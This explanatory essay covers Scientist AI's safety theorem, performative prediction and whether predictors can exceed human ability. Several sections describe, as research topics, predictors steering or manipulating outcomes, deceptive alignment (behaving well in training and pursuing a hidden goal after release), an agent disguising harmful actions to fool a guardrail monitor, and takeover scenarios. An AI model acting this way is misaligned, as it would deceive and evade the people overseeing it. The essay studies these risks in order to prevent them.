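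Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range comes true. A predictor could keep the marker near +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above. This means forecasting 75% at both −3 and +3. But a predictor that treats left and right alike must forecast 25% at one of these points if it forecasts 75% at the other, so it can't steer the marker towards +5.

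It does not rule out steering towards 0, because forecasting 75% at −3 and 25% at +3 is symmetrical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say the mathematical property is hard to verify from a system's answers and that its exact relationship to the plain-language rule needs more work.

### The safety bound

A training run could obey the rule and still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this. The designers specify a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers.

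The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the Bayesian posterior. It then uses two numbers:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks with random starting values that nobody has trained yet.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

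The result is

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Suppose at most one untrained Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training increases that fraction up to 100-fold. The chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in ten million. If training can increase the fraction 100-million-fold, the upper limit is one in ten.

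The proof is a few lines of algebra. If 30% of training runs end in one band and 70% in another, the dangerous fraction in each band is by definition at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over both bands is too. The same reasoning works for any number of bands. It would also work for reinforcement learning if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite, though $C_{\text{bad}}$ might be enormous. The theorem is correct, but it gives no reason to think these designs are safe until somebody shows that the two numbers are small.

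### Are the two numbers small?

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. The Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 healthy users for the chatbot to gradually harm them all. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of Predictors that make all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20000}$.

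They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. But a real network's errors often share a cause. If one Predictor in a thousand generally underrated slow psychological harm, all 10,000 errors could occur together, and the dangerous fraction would be closer to one in a thousand.

An appendix to the paper makes the argument geometrically, treating a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If there are 10,000 questions and 100 of them matter for the harm, an arrow in a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. The chance that it has 10% or more is below $10^{-313}$. This calculation also depends on the errors pointing in random directions. According to the paper, the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can vary widely with little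 effect on its loss.

The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that once developers remove every reward for consequences, no training signal points towards dangerous Predictors. Only an accidental correlation could make them more common. This is plausible, but accidental correlations can be strong. Training favours the kinds of network that its small adjustments can easily reach. If networks that contain some sort of planner are easy to reach, and some of those planners are dangerous, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large even without any reward for consequences.

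Nobody has measured either number, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The low-loss bands, where a successful training run ends, are especially hard to measure. A network with random starting values almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers could draw random networks for years without finding one in these bands.

The proposed tests are indirect. Researchers could train many Predictors from different starting values and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would count against the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also check whether information available to the training procedure, such as the size of its adjustments, reveals which Predictors are dangerous. If it does, training could be concentrating on them. Methods from statistical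 physics might help estimate the frequency of very rare networks.

The safety case also assumes that a perfect copy of the Bayesian posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small risks may accumulate. If each answer raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, 1,000 answers would multiply the odds by about 22,000. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a Predictor does not count as dangerous if it would cause harm in a way that the data do not indicate.

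A simpler result does not assume that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. With enough computing, the Predictor should approach the posterior and become equally safe. This result still depends on the premise about the guardrail, and it gives no assurance about a Predictor whose training stops before that point, as all real training does.

The paper excludes deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, errors caused by too little data or computing, agents that use the Predictor as a component, and interactions between several Predictors. In its announcement of the paper, LawZero concluded that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That conclusion is reasonable for the one risk the paper covers, since a Predictor closer to the posterior has less room for hidden steering. It doesn't hold for misuse, because a more accurate Predictor would be more useful to someone making a poison. Lu and Bengio place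 the Predictor among several layers of protection, including independent monitoring and restricted permissions.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an accurate predictor can affect what happens, as in the earlier bank example. Suppose now that a forecast of 5% keeps depositors calm, so the chance of a run is 5%, while a forecast of 95% starts a panic and makes the chance 95%. Both forecasts are accurate and have the same expected log loss, 0.29 bits. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either, but the choice between them will probably decide whether the bank survives.

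Researchers call this performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for how a forecast of a bank run affects the probability of one. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. Under log loss, however, the predictor scores best by forecasting about 97%, which makes the probability of a run about 94%. The expected loss is then 0.36 bits, compared with 0.47 for an accurate forecast of 10% or 90%. A predictor that maximised its score would therefore make a run likely and overstate its probability.

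Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to one that comes true. No rule can guarantee this for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

These results apply to a predictor that takes its own influence into account when it maximises its score. Training on a fixed record of the past gives it no opportunity to do so, because changing a forecast about 2019 does not change what happened in 2019. Oesterheld and colleagues report that several methods that train a predictor repeatedly on the outcomes of its own forecasts also lead to forecasts that come true, or nearly so. But that doesn't determine whether the bank gets the 5% forecast or the 95% one. In Scientist AI, an explicit rule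 in the scaffold chooses between them.

Hudson describes other ways a predictor might come to steer. A network might learn to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Or it might report the evidence faithfully throughout training, when all the questions concern the past, and behave differently once its answers can affect the outcome. Consequence invariance doesn't directly prevent either, because neither involves rewarding an effect in the world.

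Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would train the Predictor to treat its published answer as imposed from outside, and to predict what follows from it. They suggest including small artificial cases in which publishing a forecast changes the outcome. This method also addresses a criticism of the 2025 design, in which the Predictor would make predictions as though nobody would read them. Researchers could test the newer method on small models with little compute.

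Hudson's own remedy is for people who use predictions to choose between actions. Suppose one treatment cures half of patients and another cures a quarter. A predictor is scored only on the treatment the doctor chooses. If it reports both cure rates accurately, the doctor chooses the better treatment and the expected log loss is 1 bit. If it reports that the better treatment cures only 20%, the doctor chooses the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.81 bits.

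Hudson proposes scoring each of two predictors by its accuracy minus the other's. A predictor then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps both equally. If one predictor reports 20% for the better treatment and the other reports the true 50%, a doctor who acts on the more hopeful figure will choose that treatment, and the inaccurate predictor will do worse by 0.32 bits. The main proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. In a small simulated environment, training with these scores prevented manipulation and removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

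### Goals inside a trained predictor

A much older worry is that a network trained only to predict might contain something that pursues goals of its own. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that a system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. Several would also apply to other predictors.

One objection, from Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about. The part of the network that makes these decisions would have accuracy as its goal, and it could become more accurate by taking over the world's computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part needs to model only how its decisions affect the current calculation, which ends when the network outputs its answer. Its training would include no examples of its decisions affecting anything outside that calculation, so the simplest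 model of its situation would leave such effects out.

Yudkowsky also argues that a network that can predict people who plan must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. Working out which emails a manufacturer would send to get computers built, for example, would not send them.

The best-known argument concerns deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A network with its own goal might predict well during training so that training leaves the goal intact, then pursue the goal after release. Cohen and Hutter think this would be hard to sustain. The network would need one part to compute the correct prediction and another to determine whether to output it. During training the second part would always allow the output, so a constant "yes" would work just as well, and training would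 tend to gradually remove that part or repurpose it. They concede that this argument depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive, especially if the two parts share the same internal numbers.

Their reply about the simplest model is less convincing for Scientist AI than for an imitator. It assumes that the network doesn't need to represent how its answers affect the world, but the Predictor has to learn this to answer questions such as "what would happen if the system published a forecast of 95%?" The 2025 proposal described Scientist AI as lacking situational awareness, and critics doubted that a system good at explaining the world would fail to form theories about itself. The 2026 version explicitly includes the Predictor's published answers among the things it predicts. A Predictor can represent an answer's effects without choosing the answer because of them, and consequence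 invariance is supposed to maintain this separation. No experiment has yet shown that it does so in a highly capable network.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would be dangerous only if it produced many coordinated errors, so the safety bound covers it. They add that a hidden planner would tend to appear in the Explainer's statements or make the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. However, a goal inside the network could be the shared cause that coordinates thousands of errors. The reply therefore depends on the same two unmeasured numbers, and on whether the explanations reveal what the network has learned, a problem Bengio, Richardson and colleagues regard as only partly solved.

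Paul Christiano raised a possibility that affects the Bayesian posterior itself, not only a network's approximation of it. A Bayesian predictor gives some weight to every theory that fits the data, including the theory that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data and will insert a harmful false answer when it suits them. Cohen and Hutter reply that this theory can be shortened by leaving out the beings and keeping only the world they are supposed to be simulating.

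If leaving out the beings makes a theory 20 bits shorter, the theory that includes them starts out about a million times less likely than the one that doesn't, and stays so as long as both fit the data equally well. This is reassuring if the true difference is 20 bits or more, but nobody knows how to calculate it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add that if a theory about a malicious agent did gain weight, the Predictor would give higher estimates of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

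### Is it safe to imitate people?

Cohen and Hutter also argue that imitating humans is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training discourages bad imitations.

This seems to conflict with Bengio's view that imitating people is a source of danger, although Michael Cohen is an author of both papers. The two views are compatible if the danger depends on ability. A system that copies human drives and has human abilities may be no more of a threat than a person. The same drives could be far more dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities, or in one that developers later trained with rewards.

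Cohen and Hutter's case depends partly on people's limited ability. Nobody has taken control of humanity, largely because nobody could, so history gives little evidence of what people would do if they could. The second half of the argument holds up better, since few people at any level of power would want everyone to die, but it doesn't rule out tyranny.

In another scenario, a model continues a story about an AI that takes over the world, and the model ends up taking over the world itself. They reply that the model would write what a human author would write, and that no human author knows a plan that would succeed. This reply depends even more on the model's limited ability, but their arguments about hidden goals don't rely on it.

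Other work on imitation accepts a similar limit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the people it imitates. It suggests predicting people instead, perhaps including more capable people who might exist in future, though even this could not go beyond what some conceivable human could do. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter expected an imitation learner to roughly match its mentor. They hoped that a different kind of agent, designed to be cautious, would do significantly better than some mentors.

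Human-level ability would not guarantee safety either. A company could run thousands of copies of an imitator day and night, and together they might do things that no individual could. The argument from human limits is also weaker for Scientist AI, because its designers want it to assess what is true and not merely what people would say. If it succeeds, it may exceed human ability, in which case the argument would no longer apply.

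### Objections to how people would use it

Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that it drew too sharp a line between predictors and agents. A network that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but adding a short program that plays the highest-rated move turns it into a chess player. As with a base model in a loop, the added program makes the network part of an agent, but how the network was trained may still matter. An honest predictor gives the same rating whatever its users intend to do with it, rather than choosing its output to bring about a result as an agent does.

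Training methods also differ in how likely they are to produce an agent. Rewarding a system for a company's share price over several years seems much more likely to produce one than rewarding it for short programming tasks, and predicting a fixed dataset seems less likely still. However, the safer methods might need more computing to reach the same ability, and unwanted goals might be more likely to develop in a larger network trained for longer. A fair comparison would therefore use systems of equal ability, and nobody has made one for Scientist AI.

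A second objection is that people may act on dangerous advice. A system asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that includes building a powerful agent. This is Yudkowsky's old objection to tool AI. The safety bound does not address it, since a plan can be harmful even if the system reports every probability honestly. Scientist AI relies here on the guardrail, and on people specifying harmful events well enough for the guardrail to detect them.

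When the guardrail monitors an AI agent much more capable than the Predictor, the agent might disguise a harmful action as harmless, and the Predictor could then approve it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues classify this as an honest error, outside the scope of their theorem, unless the Predictor had enough evidence to recognize the harm. LawZero's first planned product is a guardrail of this kind, so its safety will depend heavily on how capable the Predictor is.

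## Does learning from human text hold a model to human ability?

The simplest reason to expect a ceiling at human level is that a language model learns to imitate people, and a perfect imitation of a writer is no better than the writer. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a version of this for a model trained on several experts' answers to the same questions, with no labels showing who wrote which. With unlimited data, the model gets the lowest log loss by matching the mixture of the experts' answers, so its average score is the average of theirs. If three doctors reach the right diagnosis 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a model that perfectly imitates this mixture is right 60% of the time, less often than the best doctor.

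More text or a larger network would not help, because the proof allows for as much of both as the model can use. But the proof assumes that the model picks its answers at random, in proportion to its predicted probabilities, and that every expert contributes equally on every topic. If either assumption fails, a model can do better than everyone it learned from.

### Predicting an author can be harder than being the author

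In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) rejects an earlier step in the argument. He points out that anything a person writes counts as human writing, but a model in pretraining has to give a high probability to the particular words that person chose. His clearest example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The author can multiply 7,907 by 7,919 and write down 62,615,533 first, but a model has to factor that number to predict what comes next.

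Other kinds of text are also harder to predict than to write. Researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper report what they observed, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. To predict which mistakes a person will make, a model needs to represent how that person thinks, and perhaps the right answer as well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

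*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The writer of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name in the final chapter has to solve the crime. If there are six equally likely suspects, a guess has a log loss of 2.6 bits, while a model that gives the murderer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits. Training therefore favours solving the crime, even if no human detective could solve it.

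Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected mostly to Yudkowsky's further claim that the prediction task is harder than being a human. One objection was that people could always be better at being human, so that task has no maximum either. Another was that the lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. The second objection seems right. Yudkowsky gives a good reason why imitation need not impose a ceiling at human level, but he doesn't show that any model will exceed that level.

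*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds an analogy with the brain. According to the theory of predictive coding, brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input, and people can do more than predict. The analogy is a reason not to infer a system's limits from the name of its training task, but it supports little more than that because brains and language models differ in many other ways.

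### When training fails to find the skill

Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models won't factor numbers of any significant size. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) makes the point formally, using text of the form "The prime factors of m are…". A program can produce such text quickly by choosing the primes first and multiplying them to get m. But an efficient model that predicted this text well, one word at a time, could also factor large numbers efficiently. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, no such model exists, so more training cannot produce one.

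A model can fail to learn even easy factoring. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained a network with about 400 million parameters on 100 million examples, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product. When the product came first, a perfect predictor would have removed all of the roughly 13 bits of uncertainty about the larger prime, but the model removed only 0.8 bits. Given both the product and the larger prime, it predicted the smaller prime almost perfectly. When the primes came first, the model partly learned to multiply.

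A laptop can factor numbers of this size almost instantly by trying each of the 9,592 primes below 100,000. The text therefore contained enough information for a short program to find the answer, but training did not produce a network that did the same calculation. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that networks of a reasonable size can't represent efficient factoring, in which case no amount of training would help.

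Finzi and colleagues varied the difficulty of the hidden calculation. Their program, a cellular automaton, applied a simple rule four times to a row of 32 random bits. The model was given the starting row with some bits missing and had to predict the final row, so it had to work out the missing bits as the final row was revealed. It could learn to do this, but the computing it needed grew exponentially with the number of missing bits, as if it had to try every combination. Five missing bits have 32 combinations, and 30 have about a billion.

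In a second test, the program made up a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols would follow each symbol, then generated 512 symbols from it. The program gave the model the symbols and only part of the table. The model learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, and its loss fell to the theoretical minimum. The program never estimated anything, because it had the whole table. So the model acquired a skill that the source of its data had not used, as Yudkowsky's argument implies.

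A chess experiment in the same paper suggests that models can learn more from harder prediction problems. One model was trained on games written as a list of moves followed by the final position. Another was given the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. This task is harder, and the second model's loss was higher. After further training on two new tasks, the second model matched the first at solving chess puzzles and was clearly more accurate at judging how far ahead a player was.

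Real text gives a much weaker signal than these experiments. Solving the murder lowers a model's total loss by about 2.4 bits in a novel of perhaps 100,000 words, or 0.00002 bits per word. The model can usually lower its loss far more by learning the author's favourite phrases. Published writing also often leaves out intermediate steps. Mathematics papers, for example, rarely describe failed attempts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) discusses work that found that some multi-step tasks can't be learned from examples unless the text shows each intermediate step. A model may therefore learn a superhuman skill much more easily when the text shows how to build it from smaller ones.

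### People and models at the same prediction task

Language models have been better than people at predicting ordinary web text for years. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues asked 60 people to guess each token (a word or word fragment) in passages from web pages before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was right 56% of the time, and a model more than a thousand times smaller beat every participant. Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

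People were at a disadvantage on word fragments because they had not studied how the models' vocabulary divides words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, but this also excluded many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

A second experiment measured probabilities, since a single guess doesn't show how confident a person was. In it, 54 people saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by a small model, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 such comparisons, the researchers estimated that people had a higher log loss than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The size of this gap is uncertain, because some participants found the scoring confusing and people are often bad at stating calibrated probabilities.

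These small models wrote much less coherent text than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Predicting web text also rewards a broad memory for names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* warns that this memory may be why the models predict better than people, which leaves open whether they can plan. So the models exceeded human ability at predicting text but not at writing it.

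The proof in *Transcendence* explains part of the difference. A model might predict a weak chess player's blunders better than any grandmaster could, but if it chooses its moves at random from those predictions, it will blunder as often as that player. To play better than the people it learned from, it has to choose moves from its predictions in another way.

### Chess models that outplayed their sources

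Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess games from Lichess. They trained separate models on games between players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. The researchers never gave the models the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

They then varied the temperature, a setting that determines how a model chooses from its predicted probabilities. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1, it plays them in those proportions. In the usual method, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always plays the first move.

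Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the results were:

| Highest-rated player in the training data | Model's rating | Gain over that player |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1450 | About 450 points |
| 1300 | About 1500 | About 200 points |
| 1500 | No higher than its best players | None |

Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them. The first model therefore outplayed everyone in its training data by a wide margin, without rewards or human annotation, but only at low temperatures, as the proof requires.

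The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In the 1000 model's games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is consistent with weak players usually choosing sensible moves and occasionally making a serious mistake. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move is often a good one.

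The 1500 model probably failed to improve because its sources were less varied. In positions that came up often enough to compare, players in the 1000 group chose the most varied moves and players in the 1500 group the least. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that random errors don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger players presumably understand the game in a way the 1500 group doesn't, and a model can't gain that understanding by choosing the group's most popular move.

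None of these models was superhuman at chess. Even the weakest Stockfish setting tested would be expected to beat the 1000 model. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of new abstract reasoning, or of solutions that no human expert could devise.

### What a majority can and cannot correct

Choosing the likeliest answer works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data. Suppose five judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

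$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68.$$

If 101 judges answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all learned the same wrong answer from the same textbook, the majority will be wrong no matter how many judges there are. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If five independent judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time.

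In 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and few suspected the bacterium that causes many of them. A model that repeated the most common explanation in the medical literature of the time would have been wrong, no matter how much of that literature it was trained on.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with far less than half the vote. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made up facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest. Even when each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model trained on text from 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones, though real misconceptions are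 seldom this spread out.

### Specialists, and facts that nobody put together

Abreu and colleagues call this first method skill denoising and describe two more. In skill selection, the model relies on different people for different topics. This works when people write more about what they know, and it does not need a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, a cryptographer does the reverse, and each writes 80% of the text on their own subject. On legal questions, a model that samples at random from its predictions will be right

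$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

of the time, and the same holds for cryptography. Over an equal mixture of questions, the model scores 78% and each expert scores 60%. The proof in *Transcendence* doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that both experts write equally about everything.

In the simulation, models got nearly every fact right even when each expert knew only 1% of them, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The models' accuracy fell as experts wrote more outside their fields. The internet only partly meets the second condition. Lawyers probably write most of the detailed text about contract law, but people with no medical training write a great deal about diets and vaccines. A model can still do well on those topics if it can tell better sources from worse ones and someone asks it to follow the better ones.

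Skill generalization, the third method, means answering questions that none of the sources could answer. Suppose one expert knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born. Neither can say where the film's director was born, but a model trained on both might. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a model of about a billion parameters, which had learned the separate facts almost perfectly. Its training also included 80,000 combined facts that individual experts did know, to show it how such questions work.

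On combinations that no expert knew, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a method that used simple shortcuts, such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Varied phrasing in the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model first wrote down the connecting fact (the director's name), it got over 60% right. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in combining facts within a single step, and that Scientist AI's slow way of answering, which generates intermediate statements first, might help.

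The three methods explain how a model can know more than any individual, but all of them use knowledge that somebody already had. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not cover the discovery of new skills. In a small example of something closer to discovery, Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict a cellular automaton many steps ahead. Models that could calculate the intermediate steps eventually seemed to learn the automaton's short rule and apply it repeatedly. Models that had to give the final state directly could not do this. By the researchers' measurements, they instead learned a growing amount of information, apparently about the patterns that the rule creates and how these patterns collide. The rule itself does not describe these patterns. The researchers inferred this learning from how the models' loss fell during training, not by finding the patterns inside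 the network. A model that finds regularities in a toy world may still not find new ones in science.

A model can also outperform the model that teaches it. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) trains a student on guidance from a stronger teacher built from the same network. In most settings the student scored slightly higher than the teacher, for example 36.2 against 35.3 on mathematics tests. But the method goes beyond matching the teacher, and the paper suggests that this produces the gain, so the result is weak evidence about what imitation alone can do.

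### Asking for the work of a better author

A model's output also depends on whose text it is predicting. In the 2022 blog post *Janus Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed that language models are best understood as simulators, rather than as agents, oracles or "genies" that carry out orders. A simulator can produce text in the manner of any of these without being one. On this view, a model may answer poorly only because it is simulating somebody who would answer poorly.

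*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, tries to use this to get better work from a predictor. Conditioning means giving the model some text and asking what would most probably accompany it. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, as most articles with that title would. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation in the field, the model attempted to describe a solution, but only vaguely. They caution that nobody could tell whether this was the best the model could do. GPT-3.5 had also received further training after pretraining, so it was not a pure predictor.

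This method can select the best of the authors a model has learned to predict. To go further, a user could ask for an article from 2050, when researchers may know much more. But a model that has seen only text from the past may predict the kind of article people today would write with a 2050 date, which is usually fiction. GPT-3.5 seemed to do this. It tended to write from a present-day standpoint, and a related model often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic once researchers gave them a later date.

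*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests labelling all training text with its true date and web address, or training on text in chronological order so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. Without such a method, a user can't obtain a superhuman skill by asking for present-day text if nobody today could plausibly have that skill, because the model may have the skill and still correctly predict that the author would fail.

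A request for extraordinary text raises a different problem, because the most likely author may not be human. An exceptionally strong game of chess would almost certainly have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. The same could happen with research. Suppose a predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to human researchers curing a certain disease this year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to an undisclosed AI system doing so. If a prompt presents the cure as already published, the predictor should treat an AI author as ten times as likely as a human one.

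Hubinger and colleagues worry about this mainly because the imagined AI might be hostile. The model would then write what it predicts a manipulative AI would write, which could be dangerous even if the model were no more intelligent than a person. They consider prompting the model with worlds where AI is less likely to exist, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. But the model may already give some probability to a powerful AI existing today. Once a prompt asks for something less probable than that, the AI becomes the better explanation, whatever else the prompt contains. Feeding the model's answers back as new prompts makes this worse, since a year of research that appears overnight is even harder to attribute to people.

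This is why they would ask a model only for what some conceivable group of people could do. They set this limit for safety, and it doesn't cap what the model is able to do. A model also doesn't gain superhuman ability by predicting what a superhuman AI would write, because it can write only what it can work out for itself. They therefore recommend making requests gradually more ambitious and stopping when the answers no longer improve.

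Scientist AI outputs the probability that a claim is true, so it avoids the problems of choosing an author and setting a temperature. It would still need a way to correct errors that most of its sources share. In the case of ulcers, pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs long before 1980. A Predictor that gave those observations enough weight might have taken the bacterial explanation more seriously than most doctors did, but nobody has yet trained one on old medical records to test this.

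## On which tasks do predictors without goals already beat people?

Predictors do best on tasks where people have measured a great many correct answers and can measure new ones. Protein structure prediction and weather forecasting are two such tasks, and predictors now outperform the best earlier methods at both.

### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take years. AlphaFold 2, a neural network built by Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the chain's sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its training on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 structures measured in laboratories, and on the network's own confident predictions for about 350,000 other sequences. In 2020 DeepMind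 entered it in a blind contest based on newly measured, unpublished structures. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had deposited for other biologists to use, so nobody labelled data specifically for it. Its main limit is that its accuracy falls sharply when biologists know fewer than about 30 sequences related to a protein, because the network relies on comparing the protein with its evolutionary relatives.

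GraphCast, which Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from 39 years of global weather data. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step to forecast up to ten days. It was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GenCast, which Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues published in 2024, generates many possible forecasts so that users can estimate how likely different outcomes are. It was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of 1,320 such combinations.

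Weather services now use learned models every day. ECMWF began running its own, AIFS, in February 2025, and the US agency NOAA followed in December 2025 with a system based on GraphCast. Both kept their physics-based models running. The learned models need no human labels, but they depend on human knowledge of physics, because ECMWF reconstructed the past weather in their training data by fitting a physical model to observations.

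Chaos limits all of these models. If small errors in the starting measurements double every two days, they grow 32-fold in ten days, and halving the initial error adds only two days of useful forecast. Errors at the scale of a single cloud grow much faster, which is why meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks.

Rare events are a separate problem. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained without the strongest hurricanes underestimated such storms. When these storms were removed from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

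These successes show that a system needs neither goals nor human labels to surpass the best existing methods at a well-measured task. They are much weaker evidence about what a general question answerer could do. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but predicting whether a drug that binds to it will help patients involves trials, side effects and doctors, and no archive of 170,000 measured answers exists for that question.

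### Predicting the results of studies

BrainBench is closer to a general test of scientific judgement. Each item shows two versions of a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, one with altered results, and the test-taker has to pick the original. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) explains that a language model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model. A wider gap between the two perplexities indicates a more confident choice. In one illustration they are 1.46 and 2.17, equivalent to log losses of 0.54 and 1.12 bits per token.

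Language models averaged 81% and human experts 63% at telling real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones, according to *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). A model with extra training on neuroscience papers did even better. Both people and models were right more often when they were confident. The models were plain predictors without access to search, and their training signal was the text of the literature. People helped write the altered abstracts, but these were used only for the test.

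*Beyond Human-Like Processing* then trained small models on scientific text in reverse order. The 124-million-parameter model matched the experts and the 774-million-parameter model beat them, so performing at that level did not require reading as people do.

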